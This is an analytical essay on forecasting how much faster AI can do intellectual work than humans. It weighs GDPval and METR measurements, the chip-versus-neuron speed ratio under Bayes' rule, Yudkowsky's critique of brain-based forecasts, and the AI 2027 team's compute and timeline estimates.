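Most office work has no such test. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts judged the results without knowing which came from a machine. The models produced their answers roughly 100 times faster than the professionals.

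OpenAI also estimated how much time a professional would save by using a model and checking its work. Let *H* be the time an expert needs to do the task alone, *M* the model's time, *R* the time to review its answer and *w* the share of answers that are good enough. If the expert asks the model once, checks the answer and does the whole task again when it is not good enough, the average time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

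If the expert instead keeps asking until an answer passes, the average time is (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*. On average, the experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an answer. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and about 39% of its answers were good enough.

| Way of working | Average time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 404 minutes | 1 |
| GPT-5 alone, unchecked | 4.5 minutes | 90 |
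| Ask once, check, redo if necessary | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| Keep asking until an answer passes | 291 minutes | 1.39 |
| Ask once, with an infinitely fast model | 355 minutes | 1.14 |
| Ask once, with 80% of answers good enough | 194 minutes | 2.1 |

The last two rows show the results of OpenAI's formula for hypothetical models. Making GPT-5 infinitely fast would have saved the expert less than five minutes per task, while doubling its share of good answers would have saved nearly three hours. Even a model that was always right would make the work only 3.6 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each answer.

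These figures are pessimistic because an expert can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, but also optimistic because the reviewer may miss some bad answers. Models have improved greatly since GPT-5, which should have raised *w* and may have led some people to check less. Programmers face a similar gap between producing work and finishing it, since they now write far more code with AI but release only somewhat more software.

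The speedup has been greater on some large software jobs. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 migrated a Ruby codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job that would have taken a team two months. That is about 60 times faster, but the two months is an estimate, since no team did the work.

### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how many hours a skilled person would need to do them. They don't measure how fast the model works. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

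In METR's original method, from 2025, a curve relates a model's chance of success to the human time for a task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person takes, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%. The formula does not include the model's own running time. A model that finished a 27-hour task in 20 minutes would be 81 times as fast as a person, and one that took 54 hours would be half as fast as a person, but both could have the same time horizon.

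Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. This means that models can handle longer and harder tasks, not that they finish the same task twice as fast. Faster chips therefore do not lengthen a time horizon by themselves, although they might help a slow model finish before a test's time limit.

The human times are uncertain as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long the long ones would take people. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A speedup calculated by dividing these human times by a model's running time has the same uncertainty.

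Speed also means little when a model cannot do the task well enough. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's November update that required judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As with the failed attempts at open-ended research, neither task produced an acceptable result to time.

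The Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, allows a direct comparison of times. Contestants have six hours for 12 problems. Axiom (2026) reports that its system received the December 2025 problems as each part of the exam began, solved eight of them within the exam time, and solved the other four later. Few contestants solve close to eight problems, and the system had to write its solutions in Lean, which takes more work than writing them for a human marker. Still, it needed more time than the exam allows to solve the other four, so even a very capable system is not automatically thousands of times faster than people.

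The broadest measurement, which covers a whole company's research instead of single tasks, shows only a modest speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

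## How strongly the speed ratio should count in a forecast

A forecast of how much AI will speed up research can start from METR's factor of about two, which is based on a company's actual work, or from Harris's factor of a million, which is based on the speed of circuits. How much circuit speed should raise the forecast depends on whether circuits would be slower in a world where the vast speedup never happens.

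### A fact that both sides expect

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this precise. For two rival beliefs A and B,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true).

Some people believe that machines as able as human researchers will deliver results at least 1,000 times sooner than people do, while others believe the gain will be smaller. Both groups expect chips to tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. If that fact is 99% likely under both views, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1. Anyone who gave the first view a one in five chance before learning this should still give it one in five.

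Circuits were already 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons when von Neumann compared them in the 1950s, yet no machine of that decade could do research. Clock speeds have also changed little during AI's recent progress. Bostrom used a 2 GHz processor as his example in 2014, and an engineer commenting on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the H100 at 1.755 GHz. In 2014 no program could beat a professional Go player on even terms. By 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures, and faster clocks had contributed almost nothing to that progress.

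Harris can answer that his claim begins with a machine that already matches a research team, so computers that could not do research don't test it. That is right, but it also means the ratio gives no information about when such a machine will arrive. Testing the claim requires machines that match people at something. The chess programs of 1997 are one case, if Erdil is right that they needed far more time than a grandmaster to play as well, even though their processors ticked far faster than neurons fire.

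The ratio is evidence against a different belief, that human thought is already nearly as fast as physics allows, because fast switches would be surprising if that were true. The percentages in this example are invented, except for those in the last column, which are calculated from the others using Bayes' rule.

| Belief | Before | Chance of million-fold faster switches if true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
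| Human thought is near the physical speed limit | 30% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Machines can think far faster, but results come less than 1,000 times sooner | 50% | 90% | 71.1% |
| Machines can think far faster, and results come at least 1,000 times sooner | 20% | 90% | 28.4% |

The probability of a vast speedup rises from 20% to 28%, but only because the speed ratio rules out the hypothesis of a physical limit. The odds of a vast speedup against a more modest one are still two to five. A forecaster who never believed in a physical limit would learn nothing from the ratio, and few people who argue about AI forecasts believe in that limit.

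### Figures from ten to ten million

A forecaster who still wanted to multiply by the speed ratio would have to choose which ratio to use, and published figures span six orders of magnitude, depending on what their authors compare.

| What the figure compares | Ratio | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks that people and the models of early 2024 could both do | 10 to 100 | Harder tasks, which only people could do |
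| Words a model writes and words a person types | About 20 | Quality, and how many words a problem takes |
| Bits per second in a self-driving car and in human behaviour | 100 or more | Whether the bits matter to research |
| Neural spikes, at 1,000 machine steps each | 10,000 | The steps that decide whether a neuron fires, and delays between chips |
| A human brain and the fastest one that Yudkowsky thought physics allowed | 1 million | Whether anyone can build it |
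| Ticks of a chip and firings of a neuron | 10 million | Everything that turns ticks into a thought |

Including the multiplication of whole numbers would extend the range to ten billion. Averaging the figures would not help, because they measure different things. A car's engine speed, its top speed and the time it needs to cross London at rush hour all describe how fast it is, but someone planning a journey would use the figure closest to that journey, not the average. For research, the closest figure is the time a machine takes to reach a result that researchers would accept.

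At a ratio of 100, Harris's week holds about two years of thought, and at ten million it holds 192,000 years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the forecaster's reason for choosing one ratio over another, and that reason has to come from something other than the speed of transistors.

### Once someone has timed the machine

In 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote about sped-up minds, nobody could time a machine doing general intellectual work, so the ratio of hardware speeds was among the few numbers available. Forecasters can now measure how fast models generate text and how long they take to finish a job, and once they have those figures, the clock rate adds very little. In Erdil's calculation, the same A100 at the same clock rate could generate 50 tokens a second or 1,100, depending on how efficiently its owner wanted to use it.

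Measurements can also help us judge which of two rival beliefs is more likely. OpenAI's fast service for GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard one, but it finished professional tasks only 5.6 times as fast. Suppose a speedup of less than sevenfold was 5% likely if output rises in proportion to thinking speed, and 50% likely if other delays limit output. This result would then make the odds that other delays limit output ten times higher.

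A speedup in thinking could be measured more directly, without counting neurons or clock ticks. One reader of Erdil's post wondered how much someone could speed up a simulated street before the software that drives Waymo's robot taxis failed to keep up. The answer would be a thinking speedup for driving. Nobody has an equivalent test for research, partly because a simulated laboratory would have to give the right results for experiments that no one has done.

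Completed projects give more direct evidence of how fast intellectual work can go, though they combine the speed of each agent with the number of agents. The classification of finite simple groups went perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than a human team would have managed, but much of that gain came from dozens of agents working around the clock. A forecaster can roughly separate those contributions, but can't do the same with the switching ratio because it doesn't include any measured gain in intellectual work.

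METR's factor of two is weaker evidence against a vast speedup than it seems. AI 2027, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has AI research accelerating until superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that the scenario put the speedup in AI software progress at about 1.5 times in early 2026. So even people who expect an explosion expected the speedup to be small at this stage. The trend in the speedup will be more informative than its present size.

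### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based forecasts

In 2021, Yudkowsky himself attacked a closely related argument in an imaginary dialogue with people who had used the brain's computing power to predict when AI would arrive. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated in 1988 that a brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI at around the same time. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

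Yudkowsky argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first of these but had no way to graph the other two. To show how little the graph alone helps in forecasting the date, Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because machines use energy so differently from brains, and he argued that they use computation just as differently.

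Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system and gave a median date of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at the dispute from 2026. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and so far none has, but he was right to expect AI sooner than 2050. Cotra's largest error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient in their use of computing each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. With smaller errors included, effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the report's 3.6-fold. With the newer figures, a later version of the model gives 2030.

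Comparing computers with the brain did surprisingly little harm to forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says forecasts of this type have a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people believed at the time. One reason is that the forecast date depends only on the logarithm of the brain estimate. When effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold mistake about how much computing power a mind needs moves the forecast date by about one year.

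The argument from speed isn't protected from errors in this way, because Harris multiplies by the ratio directly. A tenfold mistake turns his 20,000 years into 2,000 or 200,000. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies more strongly to Harris than to the forecasts Yudkowsky was criticising. If machines use computation differently from brains, they also use time differently. Like Moravec, Harris can look up one quantity but has to guess others. We know how long a clock tick lasts, but not how many ticks the first machine with a researcher's ability will need for each thought, or how long it will spend waiting for data.

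In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky used the slowness of neurons to argue that a skilled builder could make a mind from fewer operations than a brain performs. He can defend both positions because a claim about what is possible needs much less evidence than a prediction. A fast mind is possible if any design for one would work, however long people take to find it. But a forecaster who wants to predict how fast the first capable machine will be, or when it will appear, has to know which design people will build.

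Supporters of Cotra's report similarly read it as a rough limit on how late AI could arrive, since by the time one known method became affordable, someone would use either that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky replied that even a limit holds only if the known method would work, and he thought it probably wouldn't. The limit on speed is better supported, because brains already perform quick acts of recognition in about a hundred steps. A machine that copied their method on fast enough hardware would also be fast.

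Still, a real physical limit may be of little use in a forecast when technology is far from reaching it. In 1800 the speed of light already limited how quickly news could cross the Atlantic, but the wind was a better predictor of when a letter would arrive. The speed of light became a much better guide once engineers had laid telegraph cables. Similarly, the switching ratio should count for more in a forecast of what engineers might achieve after decades of work on fast minds than in a forecast of the first machine that can do research.

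### Room for faster thought

The best case for the ratio starts from that limit. Ordinary chips carry out logical steps at everyday temperatures millions of times faster than neurons do, so the pace of human thought reflects how evolution built brains rather than a natural pace for thought itself. This discovery about minds holds even if no machine ever gets near a million-fold speedup.

Erdil recalls that Yudkowsky made the argument in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, contrasting processors at 1 GHz with brains at 1 to 100 Hz. In Erdil's summary, the only barrier was software, because processors were running "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's. The argument therefore depends on having software that can do a task as well as a person. Once it exists, its owners can look for ways to run it faster, and the ratio gives them reason to expect that they will find some. OpenAI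 has already made GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster by running it on different hardware.

Some of Erdil's critics argued for no more than this. One expected AI to run a start-up at least 10 to 100 times faster than a person once the algorithms improved, but agreed that dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate was "not the right calculation", though not entirely irrelevant. Another counted the clock comparison as one of several strong reasons to expect much faster thought. Erdil agreed that AI could think faster than people but denied that it was doing so by seven orders of magnitude.

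A forecast of a 10- to 100-fold speedup requires a large ratio but hardly depends on its exact value. If neurons fired 10,000 times faster, the ratio would fall from ten million to 1,000, which would still leave room for a hundredfold speedup. The critics base their confidence in this forecast mostly on what machines already do and on how much better software might get.

### The speedups that forecasters assume

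Most forecasters who put a number on thinking speed choose one in the same range, and the most detailed derivation doesn't use the speed of neurons. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projects that a leading company's AI researchers will average about 20 times human thinking speed during 2027. By the end of that year, the company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

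Dean starts from how fast chips can read memory. He imagines 1,000 chips of a type that a leading company might have in 2027, each reading 720 terabytes a second, and a model with ten trillion weights. If every chip runs its own copy of the weights and works on 440 streams of text at once, the company has 440,000 AI researchers, each writing 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share each copy and each group works on only ten streams, the company has 1,000 researchers, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each researcher is then 30 times faster, but the total falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Dean guesses that the company would choose something in between.

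To turn tokens into a thinking speedup, Dean also needs a speed for human thought. He equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at ten words a second, about two and a half times as fast as people read. The same AI would write about 125 times as fast as people read and nearly 600 times as fast as the average person types. Dean's quarterly table implies a lower speedup. It has 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second at the end of 2027, which is about 32 times his human speed if a token is three-quarters of a word.

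By the same conversion, OpenAI's fast service already writes about 560 words a second, or 56 times Dean's figure for human speed. Some customers therefore had the writing speed he expected for the end of 2027 more than a year early, but without the research speedup that goes with it in the scenario.

Faster thinking accounts for little of the acceleration in the scenario. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, Dean's AI researchers become 1.9 times faster and twice as numerous, while the multiplier on AI research progress rises from 4 to 2,000. Nearly all of that 500-fold increase has to come from AI that is better at research. Lifland told Filan that the team finished most of the computing forecast early and used it in the story, and that adjusting its numbers somewhat usually changes little else.

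The same project distinguishes speed of thought from speed of results. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time a human engineer needs. The agent need not write or think 30 times faster, since it might, for example, make fewer false starts. The definition also requires that a company be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

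Other forecasts state a speed without deriving it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the description of powerful AI behind Anthropic's prediction. That description gives the same range as Amodei, 10 to 100 times human speed, and adds that the physical world or other software may slow the AI down. AI 2040: Plan A, a later scenario from the AI 2027 team, relies on large numbers of AIs doing safety research and "potentially thinking much faster than humans", according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

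These forecasters changed their dates for reasons other than thinking speed. In December 2025, AI Futures Project pushed back its median date for full automation of coding by three to five years. For the five-year case, it attributed about two years to a smaller effect from early AI assistance, and about one year each to revised estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need for computing to run experiments. By then it also preferred extrapolating test results to comparing computers with brains. Three months later, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

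The group's favourite method now starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially, which gives

months to full automation = doubling time × log₂((final speedup − 1) ÷ (current speedup − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when AI can replace all the programmers. Getting there takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so starting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

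The forecast's weak point is its estimate of the current speedup. Anthropic's employees put the speedup at 4x in an April 2026 survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time, a current speedup of 4x would bring the forecast date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.2x would push it back to spring 2029. A better study of programmers could narrow that range, but measuring more accurately how fast neurons fire would not change it.
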